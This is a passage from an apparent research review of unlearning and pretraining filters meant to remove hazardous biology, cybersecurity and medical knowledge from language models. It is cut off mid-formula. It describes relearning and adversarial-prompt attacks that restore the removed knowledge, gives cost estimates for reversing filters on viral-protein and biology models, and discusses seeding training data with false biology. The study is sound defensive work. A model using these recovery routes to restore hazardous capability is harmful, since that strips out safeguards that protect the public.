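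Retraining on the missing clause restored it after a median of seven passes through the data. Retraining only on the *other* clauses also restored it within 60 passes in 46% of runs. The weights moved back almost exactly along the line on which unlearning had pushed them, so random drift is a poor explanation for the recovery. The researchers also trained a new network to copy the original's behaviour on the other clauses only. Its weights were arranged differently, and retraining it on those clauses never brought the missing one back. For a similar reason, unlearning may last longer in a language model if the unlearned model is distilled into a new one.

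### Neurons that hold the answer down

In language models, some of the suppression shows up in individual neurons. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, made a three-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn facts about celebrities, and measured how much each neuron contributed to the right answer before and after:

contribution = h × ∂P(answer) / ∂h

Here *h* is the neuron's activation, and the derivative is how much the answer's probability would change if that activation rose slightly. A positive result means the neuron makes the answer more likely.

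If unlearning erased a fact, neurons' positive contributions to the answer should shrink. For most of the methods, they shrank less than the negative contributions grew, so the neurons that supported the answer still largely did so, but other neurons now cancelled them out. Yang and colleagues then modified one method, gradient difference, by adding a penalty that stopped the negative contributions from growing. After retraining on a tenth of the unlearned facts, the model with the penalty answered 15% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 48% for plain gradient difference. This result is stronger evidence than the measurements alone because it shows that preventing the suppression makes recovery harder.

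The penalty helped less against harmless retraining. After fine-tuning on 1,000 general instructions, the model with the penalty recovered 13% of the facts and the one treated with RMU recovered 14%.

### Changes in the directions that many texts share

Xiao and colleagues analyzed the activations as a whole using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most from one text to another. In target-domain text, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Retraining reversed a much smaller share of the movement along the minor components.

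Their theory gives the share of the change along component *k* that retraining undoes:

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ_k² × T)

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. Take a dominant component that has recovered by 90% after some number of steps. A component with a hundredth of its variance will have recovered by about 2%. The retraining text and the held-out text share the dominant directions, so each retraining example helps to undo the change for all the others. This is the shared switch of the toy example, spread over several directions.

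To test whether these directions matter, the researchers started from MLP Breaking with CIR and excluded the 32 most dominant directions from unlearning, a method called MCU. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after retraining was 31.6%, compared with 37.6% when they excluded 32 random directions, which was about the same as with no exclusion. But MCU does little by itself. On biology, it reduced RMU's accuracy after retraining only from 49.8% to 48.7%. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, which removes dominant components from the gradient before each update.

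### Recovery from harmless text

Unlearned facts can also come back when the retraining text contains none of them, an effect researchers call benign relearning. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, concluded that the effect depends on the topic of the retraining text. Text about Harry Potter restored unlearned facts about Harry Potter better than text about wizards in general, and both did better than meaningless filler.

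*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two flaws in that comparison. The sets of retraining text differed in size, so one pass gave the model more updates from some than from others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, and BLUR measured it only at the end. When the researchers allowed every set the same number of updates and used the highest recovery reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the books.

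They then used TOFU to separate the effects of topic and sentence form. The model first unlearned everything about ten invented authors, including their names. One retraining set asked about the same authors' birthplaces and occupations. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the unlearned questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored nothing, however long it continued. Retraining on the second set brought the missing names back within a few updates.

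Unlearning seems to have taught the model to withhold an answer after a certain kind of question, so practice at answering that kind of question about anyone undoes the habit. Yoon and colleagues found that paraphrasing the questions in many ways before unlearning reduced relearning and did less harm to the model's other abilities. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why this might work. In its account, fine-tuning on less varied data leaves the model's responses more concentrated, and later training then reverses the change more strongly. Its experiments were on safety training and sentiment, though, so the link to forgotten facts is less certain.

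### Fast silence and slow forgetting

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long models retain knowledge after the corresponding behaviour disappears. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a passage for orders of magnitude more steps.

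The behaviour disappeared in a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the internal representations decayed in a time proportional to 1/η². At a third of the learning rate, losing the behaviour should therefore take three times as many updates, and losing the representations nine times as many. This is the expected pattern if a steady gradient removes the behaviour and random noise in the updates degrades the representations. After t updates of size η, steps in a constant direction add up to a distance of ηt, but steps in random directions add up to only about η√t.

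The researchers found something similar in ordinary language. A model trained on English and French stopped writing French well before 100 updates of English-only fine-tuning. When they reintroduced French at that stage, the model recovered it at once. After its representations had begun to drift, it relearned French much more slowly.

This may be why unlearning runs, which are usually short, leave so much knowledge behind. Anchoring the model to its original weights to protect other abilities makes the problem worse, since a pull toward the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the drift in the grammar experiment. But training for longer isn't an obvious solution, because noise would also wear away knowledge that should be kept if the training text doesn't exercise it. Luo and colleagues studied narrow fine-tuning, not methods designed to remove knowledge, so the timing may differ for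 RMU or NPO.

### What separates the explanations

These accounts overlap a good deal. The suppressing neurons could act along the dominant components, similar wording could activate them, and the slow drift could explain why the suppressed facts survive. The clearest disagreement is over whether topic or form matters more. Yoon's TOFU experiment supports form, but it used facts learned through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts respond differently to unlearning.

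Results on WMDP don't fully agree with the evidence that form matters. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few relevant samples fully restored the knowledge of models treated with relatives of RMU, while irrelevant samples failed. This seems to conflict with the success of the "Lorem ipsum" text, although Yoon and colleagues used different unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO. *Beyond Forgetting* also found that retraining on biology restored cybersecurity knowledge, and vice versa. Either a shared suppressing direction or the common format of the questions would easily explain this.

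The best evidence that unlearning suppresses knowledge comes from the experiments that changed the unlearning method and then measured recovery. The penalty on suppressing neurons and the exclusion of dominant components both reduced recovery. A useful next experiment would apply both to the same model, then retrain it once on similarly worded questions and once on differently worded ones. If the two together protected no better than either alone, they would probably be preventing recovery in the same way.

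### Can retraining teach the answers?

Feng and colleagues argue that many of these tests are inconclusive because they can add information to the model. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on 100 to 500 of TOFU's questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though those questions concerned different invented people it had never read about. It must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered memory.

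Prompts can carry information too. A common attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer WMDP-Bio questions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Storing the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain all of those answers. Feng and colleagues tested this by searching for a string with a model they had deliberately overfitted to the test. Putting that string in front of the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

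On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest option also scores 46%. Retraining on some of the questions could teach a model that habit, and RMU scored only 49.8% after retraining. But the habit can't fully explain the results. The best combination in the same study scored 26.4% after the same retraining, so the retraining didn't teach every model the habit, unless that method also made it harder for the model to learn from biology questions. The questions about the years of events are better evidence because their answer options are all about the same length. On those, retraining raised RMU's score from 33.0% to 64.3%, close to the original 68.4%.

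Some knowledge also returns too quickly for retraining to have plausibly taught it again. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a result in which training an RMU model on five examples from outside the target domain raised its WMDP-Bio score from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Five such examples seem unlikely to have taught the model hundreds of biology answers. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edited-out secret returned after one to three gradient updates on the secret itself. That alone would prove little, since the updates could have taught the secret again, but a small classifier could still read it from the edited model's activations every time.

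So the objection casts doubt on the exact percentages more than on the conclusion that much of the knowledge remains. The measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. Retrained models' accuracy on WMDP-Bio tended to return to its original level when scored by the probability of the option letter, but not when scored by the text of the answers, particularly after NPO. The researchers recommend that testers report how much information an attack could have added and check several answer formats. For real facts, a filtered model can serve as the control.

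### What the best methods still lose

A low score after retraining can also mean that unlearning has badly damaged the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained Llama 3.1 8B after various unlearning methods and measured how much accuracy returned on biology and cybersecurity questions. The model regained 27 percentage points after RMU, but at most about one after gradient ascent or gradient difference. Those two methods had increased its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, at least a hundredfold on ordinary text. The low recovery therefore reflected general damage rather than cleaner removal of the facts. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in their main results by allowing accuracy on retained subjects to fall by no more than 5%.

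In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), a model treated with RMU answered a question about a person's birth date with "by the day, week, and even sometimes by the month". A multiple-choice test would have recorded this only as a wrong answer.

Unlearning, like filtering, does the most unintended damage to neighbouring subjects. RMU cut accuracy by 48% of its original value on the unlearned subjects and by 28% on virology, college biology and computer security. An adaptive version cut accuracy by 54% and 49%, so it damaged the neighbouring subjects almost as much as the unlearned ones. Combining MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU lowered MMLU scores by only 0.4 to 1.3 points, but MMLU averages 57 subjects, which can hide a large loss in one of them. If virology alone fell by 40 points and every subject counted equally, the average would drop by only 0.7. A developer would need separate scores for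 the neighbouring subjects to know whether the method spares them.

Xiao and colleagues also focused on relearning attacks and left jailbreaks and the effects of compressing the weights to future work. Their formula predicts that even minor components recover with enough retraining, although they argue that an attacker could not reconstruct them reliably. The penalty on suppressing neurons has clearer limits, since retraining Qwen 2.5, another three-billion-parameter model, on 30% of the unlearned facts still restored 29% of the rest.

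Other recent methods score well by leaving the original knowledge in place. *BLADE* leads several benchmarks of model outputs after unlearning. It stops suppressing a token once the model is uncertain enough about it, and it repairs damage to retained knowledge before each new step of forgetting. All its changes are in small added matrices called adapters, so switching them off restores the original model. This lets a developer reverse a mistake, but anyone who publishes the model with separate adapters also publishes the knowledge they suppress.

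*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes using a detector to recognise content from the target domain while the model is running. Even with 64 attempts per question, testers recovered at most 0.25% of the cybersecurity answers, and the attacks lowered MMLU scores by less than half a point. The detector could be very useful on a developer's own servers, but presumably not in an open-weight model.

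## What does it cost to teach a filtered model what it missed?

Facts removed by unlearning return quickly because most of them are still in the weights. A filtered model never learned the facts that were filtered out, except from documents the filter missed, so fine-tuning has to teach it the subject from the beginning. In controlled experiments, which give a rough idea of the work involved, models needed about 100 to 1,000 exposures to learn an invented fact well, and learning who designed one lighthouse doesn't help a model learn who designed another. Restoring a removed subject should therefore require training many times on text that states every missing fact, and training on unrelated text should restore none of it.

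Four studies have measured recovery in filtered models, and at first sight they disagree by a factor of about ten thousand:

| Model | Removed domain | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Hazard-related biology | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Not recovered after 305 million | About $50 per run |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Viral proteins | Loss on viral sequences | 0.8–1.3 billion | $47–79 |
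| The same model | Viral proteins | Predicting the effects of mutations | 0.26–0.39 billion | About $16–23 |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion, document filter | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 1.5 times as many as after unlearning with RMU | – |
| The same size, token removal | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 13 times as many as after RMU | – |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion, document filter | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million | Under one cent |

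The dollar figures cover only rented computing time, at $4 or $5 an hour for a high-end GPU.

### Did the biology models recover?

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the target-domain papers collected for WMDP-Bio for two passes, or about 10,000 updates. They ran this attack four times, updating every parameter in two runs and training only a small set of added parameters in the other two. Before the attack, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% on the questions that can't be guessed from the answer options and the strongly filtered one scored 34.7%, so the attack had only an 8.5-point gap to close.

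The researchers report that the filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues, however, write of the same experiment that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The researchers' account fits their paper better, since the paper describes the models as resisting fine-tuning for 10,000 steps, when the attack stopped, rather than recovering by then.

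The price is about right for the attack itself. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens needed about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That takes around ten hours on one high-end GPU, which costs $50 at $5 an hour. Full recovery would cost more, but nobody has measured how much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might work better than theirs.

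We would expect incomplete recovery from so few exposures to many of the details. The model trained on each paper twice, so it saw a detail found in only one paper twice and a detail found in 50 papers 100 times. The set includes papers that experts had used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, but training on those twice still didn't close the gap. Training on the set 100 times would raise the computing cost to about $2,500 and might still not work well, because models that see a fact in only one wording often can't use it to answer questions.

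As predicted, the filtered models' scores on hazard-related biology didn't change when the researchers repeated the procedure with unrelated Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same treatment. Most people who fine-tune open models do so for ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to a company's own documents. Doing this to a filtered model won't bring back the missing biology by accident.

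### Matching the loss in two or three updates

The medical studies used a different test for recovery. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned filtered models on papers from PubMed, an archive of biomedical research, and so did Glarou and Jaggi. Both teams counted a model as recovered when its loss on other PubMed papers was as low as the unfiltered model's.

Glarou and Jaggi's one-billion-parameter model reached that point after about 100,000 tokens. Each update used about 41,000 tokens, so the model had received two or three updates on roughly 50 passages, which is far too little text to teach medicine.

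Before fine-tuning, the filtered model's loss on PubMed papers was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's. The unfiltered model had also learned from educational web pages and had no extra training on PubMed, so it was probably not very good at predicting how researchers write. A filtered model could catch up by learning the style of a paper, including its headings, abbreviations and way of reporting statistics.

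Facts contribute surprisingly little to average loss. Suppose a 1,000-token article names Edith Vann once, and training raises the probability of "Edith" from 0.001 to 0.5. The loss on that token falls from 6.9 to 0.7, which lowers the average for the article by

(6.9 − 0.7) / 1,000 ≈ 0.006

To close a gap of 0.21 this way, a model would have to learn roughly 34 such facts per 1,000 tokens. A small improvement in predicting ordinary words throughout the article would change the average by the same amount.

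Glarou and Jaggi also measured the filtered models' loss on the text of correct answers to medical questions, before fine-tuning and again once the models matched the unfiltered model on PubMed. None of the three had become better at producing medical answers. For the largest, with 521 million parameters, the loss was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it afterwards.

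Some of the slight worsening is probably unrelated to medicine, because loss on biology questions also rose, from 0.42 to 0.66 above the unfiltered model's. A few large updates on research papers may have made the model worse at the question-and-answer format. This could hide a small gain in medical knowledge, but it's unlikely to hide the recovery of most of what the filter removed.

The same test shows how unlearning and filtering differ. Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU to the 521-million-parameter filtered model, which raised its excess loss on medical answers to 5.35. After fine-tuning on 0.16 million tokens of PubMed, the excess fell to 1.63, close to the level of the model that had only been filtered. Within a few updates, the fine-tuning undid nearly all of the damage from RMU but left the knowledge gap from filtering in place.

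Rathi and Radford compared how many tokens 1.8-billion-parameter models needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearning method RMU, token masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a larger advantage for document filtering, which resisted retraining more than ten times as long as unlearning did. The two results aren't directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, and a filtered model can match the loss on medical papers long before it knows the answers.

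Token removal may do better on the loss measure because the model has to learn medical vocabulary as well as the style of a paper. The size of this advantage is uncertain. Based on Rathi and Radford's ratios, token removal required nearly nine times as much fine-tuning as document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, which used smaller models and a stricter document filter, it required about twice as much.

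### What came back in the protein models

Loss is probably a better measure of knowledge in protein models, since viral sequences have no prose style for a model to pick up from a few examples. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that the filter had removed. The largest model matched the unfiltered one after 3,000 to 5,000 updates, which took 12 to 20 GPU-hours.

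The model's ability to predict viral mutations recovered before its loss did, which is the reverse of the medical result. On average, its predictions were as good as the unfiltered model's after about a third as many tokens, though it still lagged behind on a few individual laboratory tests at the end of the run.

Recovery was also faster for some viruses than for others. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovery on proteins from pathogens of concern took about a third as much computation as on the slowest group, which consists mainly of viruses that infect bacteria. The model had caught up on influenza A proteins by the first checkpoint. The reported cost of $47–79 comes from the slowest group, so it overstates the protection that filtering gives against the viruses people worry about most.

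The fine-tuning closed a gap of about 0.4 in the 650-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins. It also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, which someone who wanted the viral abilities would hardly notice.

One result goes against the prediction that permitted data restores nothing. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The training presumably made the filtered model better at predicting mutations in general, since it also improved the unfiltered model, which remained 0.091 ahead. A general skill like this can carry over from permitted data, unlike an arbitrary fact such as the name of a lighthouse engineer.

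### Do larger models cost more to restore?

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models need less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of the computation spent on pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that the fine-tuning needed, as a share of pretraining tokens, rises with model size, and they note that this contradicts the earlier result. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups set the amount of pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model 315 billion tokens.

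The effect is visible in the numbers from Glarou and Jaggi, who used about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens to match the loss | Share of pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% | 1 |
| 1,030 million | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 7 |

The share falls about twelvefold because the larger model had much more pretraining. But the fine-tuning takes seven times as much computation, because a larger model uses more computation per token.

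The medical and protein models still differ after this correction. The medical models needed about the same number of tokens at every size, but the protein models needed roughly 0.3 billion at 150 million parameters and 1 billion at 650 million. This is probably because the gap between filtered and unfiltered protein models widened with size, while the gap in PubMed loss was nearly the same for the two largest medical models (0.23 and 0.21). It isn't clear that the protein trend continues. Maiwald and colleagues tested the three-billion-parameter model at only four points, and the resulting range of 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens includes the figure for the 650-million-parameter model.

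The cost of fine-tuning as a share of pretraining is irrelevant to an attacker, because the developer has already paid for pretraining. The total cost of fine-tuning rose with model size in both experiments, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the number of tokens stayed the same, though, restoring a protein model with 300 billion parameters would cost $4,700 to $7,900, about 100 times as much as restoring their largest one. An organised group could still afford that, although it would deter a casual user.

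### Who can still restore the knowledge?

The need for computing power is therefore a weak barrier. O'Brien and colleagues say of their own result that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run many more. They expect finding good training data to be harder. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that a comparable fine-tuning set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable help from experts.

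The strength of this barrier depends on the subject. The WMDP-Bio papers come from PubMed, so much of the difficulty is in knowing which papers to choose, not in obtaining them. For viral proteins, even choosing is easy, because public databases label the sequences by organism. For that reason, Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of gathering data out of their estimate, but they caution that other domains may be harder. Data would be hardest to find for details that appear in few documents or that nobody has published. O'Brien and colleagues point out that researchers know little about how the effort of building a truly hazardous dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

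Filtering thus protects most against people who need the model to supply knowledge they don't have. A novice can't fine-tune a model on papers they don't know to look for, and may not know how to fine-tune one at all. An expert with the right papers can fine-tune the model on them, or paste the relevant one into the prompt to answer a single question.

However, only one person has to do the work. If an expert restores the missing knowledge in an open model and publishes the new weights, a novice can download them without having the data or skill to restore it themselves.

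## Can training make hazardous knowledge removable or harder to learn?

Anyone with the right papers can restore a filtered model's knowledge with little training, and a filter is only as good as its labels. Researchers have tried three ways to do better: training a model to store the target domain in parameters that the developer can delete, training it against the target domain during pretraining, and copying an unlearned model's behaviour into a new network. Only training against the domain has made recovery much slower than filtering does, and recovery still took very little training. Deletable parameters and copying are attractive mainly because they can come close to filtering's results with poorer labels or less computing power.

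### Sending a subject to chosen parameters

An ordinary gradient update can change every parameter in the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting each document change only some of them. In its simplest form, this adds one factor to the usual update:

θ_new = θ_old − η × m × ∇L

Here m is a mask with a 1 for each parameter the document may change and a 0 for every other parameter. For a page about Edith Vann and the Skerrow lighthouse, the developer would set the mask to 1 only for a small reserved group of parameters. Setting those parameters to zero after training deletes whatever the model stored in them.

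A developer who could label every hazardous page could filter them all out, so routing is useful only if it also works on unlabeled pages. There is some evidence that it does. In one test, Cloud and colleagues let predictions of the word "California" update only the weights that feed a single dimension of a model's activations. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" ended up closely aligned with the same dimension, although the researchers had not routed them.

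This effect is called absorption. Training on labelled pages builds units in the reserved group that help predict text on the subject. Those units are also active when the model processes an unlabelled page on the subject, and they predict part of it correctly, so the rest of the network has less error to learn from. A rival design, in which each document passes through only one module per layer, showed no absorption. This fits the explanation, because an unlabelled page in that design never activates the units that could absorb its content.

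A test on a model with 700 million parameters gave a more modest result. The researchers routed just 20 tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved units raised loss by 1.7 on biology papers from the target domain but by 1.9 on general web text, so the model needed brief retraining on general text to repair the damage. After that repair, and after retraining on two of the biology papers, loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

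### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea into selective gradient masking, which treats documents in three ways:

| Document | Parameters active while reading | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target domain | All | Reserved group only |
| Labelled as retained domain | All except the reserved group | All except the reserved group |
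| Unlabelled | All | All |

Switching off the reserved parameters for some retained documents teaches the rest of the network to work without those parameters, so deleting them does less damage. The 2024 version blocked the error signal inside the network, which also distorted updates to other parameters. The newer version computes all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

For a controlled test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target domain. They withheld the label from some of the Spanish stories and measured how much Spanish leaked into the main network. To do this, they trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish:

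leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from each document the filter misses. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

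These figures may be too favourable, partly because Spanish is unusually easy to tell from English. Deletion can also leave the right tokens with extremely low probabilities, which raises loss by more than the missing knowledge alone would. The researchers corrected for this in their main results but not in the leakage measurements.

Shilov and colleagues also examined which parameters unlabelled text updates. With masking switched off in a trained model, Spanish text produced much larger gradients, relative to parameter size, in the reserved parameters than in the others, as absorption predicts. But in the main network, the gradients from Spanish were nearly as large as those from English. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

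This uncertainty matters for single facts, which barely affect the average loss on a subject. If every page that named Edith Vann lacked a label, the model might store her name partly in the reserved group and partly elsewhere, and the part stored elsewhere would remain after the group was deleted. The experiments measured whole subjects, so they didn't test this.

A more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, the researchers trained one model with a weak filter that dropped biology articles and another with a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each model's losses as a compute penalty, the share of training that an unfiltered model could skip and still do as well. Masking gave a 99% penalty on biology, slightly more than either filter. On medicine, chemistry and the environment,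 the penalty was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. Masking also gave a 5% penalty on general knowledge, where the filtered models improved slightly because they trained on more general text instead.

Biology was about as hard to relearn after masking as after filtering. After masking or strict filtering, the model needed 92 million biology tokens to reach the unfiltered model's loss. It needed 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after the unlearning method RMU.

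The developer might also want to keep the undeleted model for trusted users. With the standard settings, that model was already poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, but deletion then raised it to only 88%, compared with about 95% for filtering. A developer therefore has to give up some safety in the public version to make the trusted version useful.

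### A separate module for each domain

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is designed to produce several such versions from one training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), each layer has an ordinary feed-forward block, called the core, and a small extra module for each restricted domain. The layer adds up their outputs:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

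Here h_in is the set of activations entering the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, a developer can offer 16 combinations of knowledge from one set of weights, or delete a module before publishing the weights.

During training, a batch of virology text passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core (half the time in the main experiment). Updating the core more often would make the full model better at virology, but would leave the model with more virology knowledge when the module is off. A batch of general text always updates the core. A fifth of the time, it also switches on and updates a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one. Unlabelled text passes through the core and all the modules, and updates them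 all.

The main experiment used a model of 800 million parameters and 16 billion tokens of general text. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp contributed 40 million tokens each. Roland and colleagues scored the results by a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training after which an ordinary model had the same loss / the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the ordinary one. When every document had a label, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, on the domains it kept and on those it removed. GRAM produced five versions from one training run, while filtering needed five runs. When half the labels were missing, the ratio on removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering.

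At a ratio of 0.60, the model matches an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, which is far from ignorance. But the ratio can't fall to zero even with perfect removal, because a model learns much of the general language in a virology paper from other text.

The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, trained on children's stories, on 128 stories from each removed category. The ratio rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering, and from 0.84 to 0.98 with an unlearning method. They ran a similar test on the 800-million-parameter models, using about half a million tokens per domain repeated up to 200 times, and the unlearned model again recovered most of what it had lost.

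GRAM performed similarly to filtering across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, both methods removed more knowledge and resisted retraining better. Part of the gain in resistance comes from the test's design, because the retraining set stayed at half a million tokens while the pretraining data grew. That set was 1.3% of each domain's pretraining text at 800 million parameters but only about 0.2% at 5 billion. The two largest sizes also had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did oddly well on the domain it kept, which the researchers attribute to poorly chosen settings.

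Roland and colleagues found that a simpler method did about as well when all the labels were present. It trains the core on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a small adapter for each restricted domain. But the adapters interfered with each other when several were on, and the method did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing.

### Training against the removed documents

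Documents that a filter removes normally go unused. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, uses the most clearly medical ones in training. The model trains on filtered text as usual, but after every 50 updates it takes one step of gradient ascent on these removed documents, which lowers the probability it assigns to their text. This adds about 2% to the computation.

An optimizer, the software that turns gradients into updates, uses running averages of recent gradients to smooth and scale each step. The method depends on keeping separate averages for ordinary training and for gradient ascent, as Glarou and Jaggi did. In a 113-million-parameter model, sharing one set of averages between the two raised medical loss by 11.0 instead of 0.5, but it also raised loss on non-medical biology by 25.6 instead of 0.6. Nearly all the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning,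 and the model relearned medicine just as quickly as it did with separate averages.

With separate averages, the one-billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens of PubMed papers to match the unfiltered model's loss, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed with filtering alone. In the smallest model, the factor was 3. Using gradient ascent throughout the pretraining of a 521-million-parameter model made recovery take 13.5 times as long as with filtering alone. Applying it to the finished filtered model, with the same documents, made recovery take only 1.06 times as long. The researchers don't know why, but ordinary training between the ascent steps may repair useful knowledge while those steps keep suppressing medical knowledge.

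The side effects were fairly small at the largest size. This table shows how much each loss rose above the unfiltered model's before any fine-tuning:

| One-billion-parameter model | General web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

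Glarou and Jaggi also tried starting the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining, with the same number of ascent steps. This made recovery slower at all three sizes they tested, but it had worse side effects in larger models. At 521 million parameters, the late start raised the factor from 13.5 to 16 and the excess loss on biology questions from 0.70 to 1.02. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model has to develop separate representations of medicine and other subjects before gradient ascent can target medicine alone, and that larger models may reach this point earlier.

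The researchers caution that recovery still takes few tokens in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and at the price of the biology attack in the previous section, the computing would cost about five cents. As with filtering, matching the loss on PubMed doesn't mean the model has regained its medical knowledge. In a longer attack of 16 million tokens, the suppressed model stayed worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model but ended up level with the token-filtered one. Compared with token filtering, suppression may therefore only delay recovery.

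### Teaching false biology instead

Gradient ascent makes the true text less likely without specifying what the model should predict instead. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six other objectives on models of 113 million parameters. Four of the six specified a replacement, but gradient ascent gave the best balance of the seven between resistance and general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the facts with false ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP-Bio papers in two ways. One version changed numbers, names and technical terms so that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other replaced the hazardous content with largely nonsensical references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the data for the annealing stage of their 6.9-billion-parameter models.

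On multiple-choice questions, the models were slightly slower to learn the real biology during fine-tuning. On the other tests, the false documents were more likely to raise scores than to lower them. False statements can't teach correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. They also doubt that the documents implanted coherent false beliefs, because Claude rewrote each one separately. Two papers might give different wrong values for the same quantity, so no single falsehood would recur often enough for the models to learn it. A more consistent set of false documents might work better, but the developer would have to write it carefully, and people who need accurate biology would get wrong answers.

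### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with the best result that unlearning could hope for. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on both languages, by minimising

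D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

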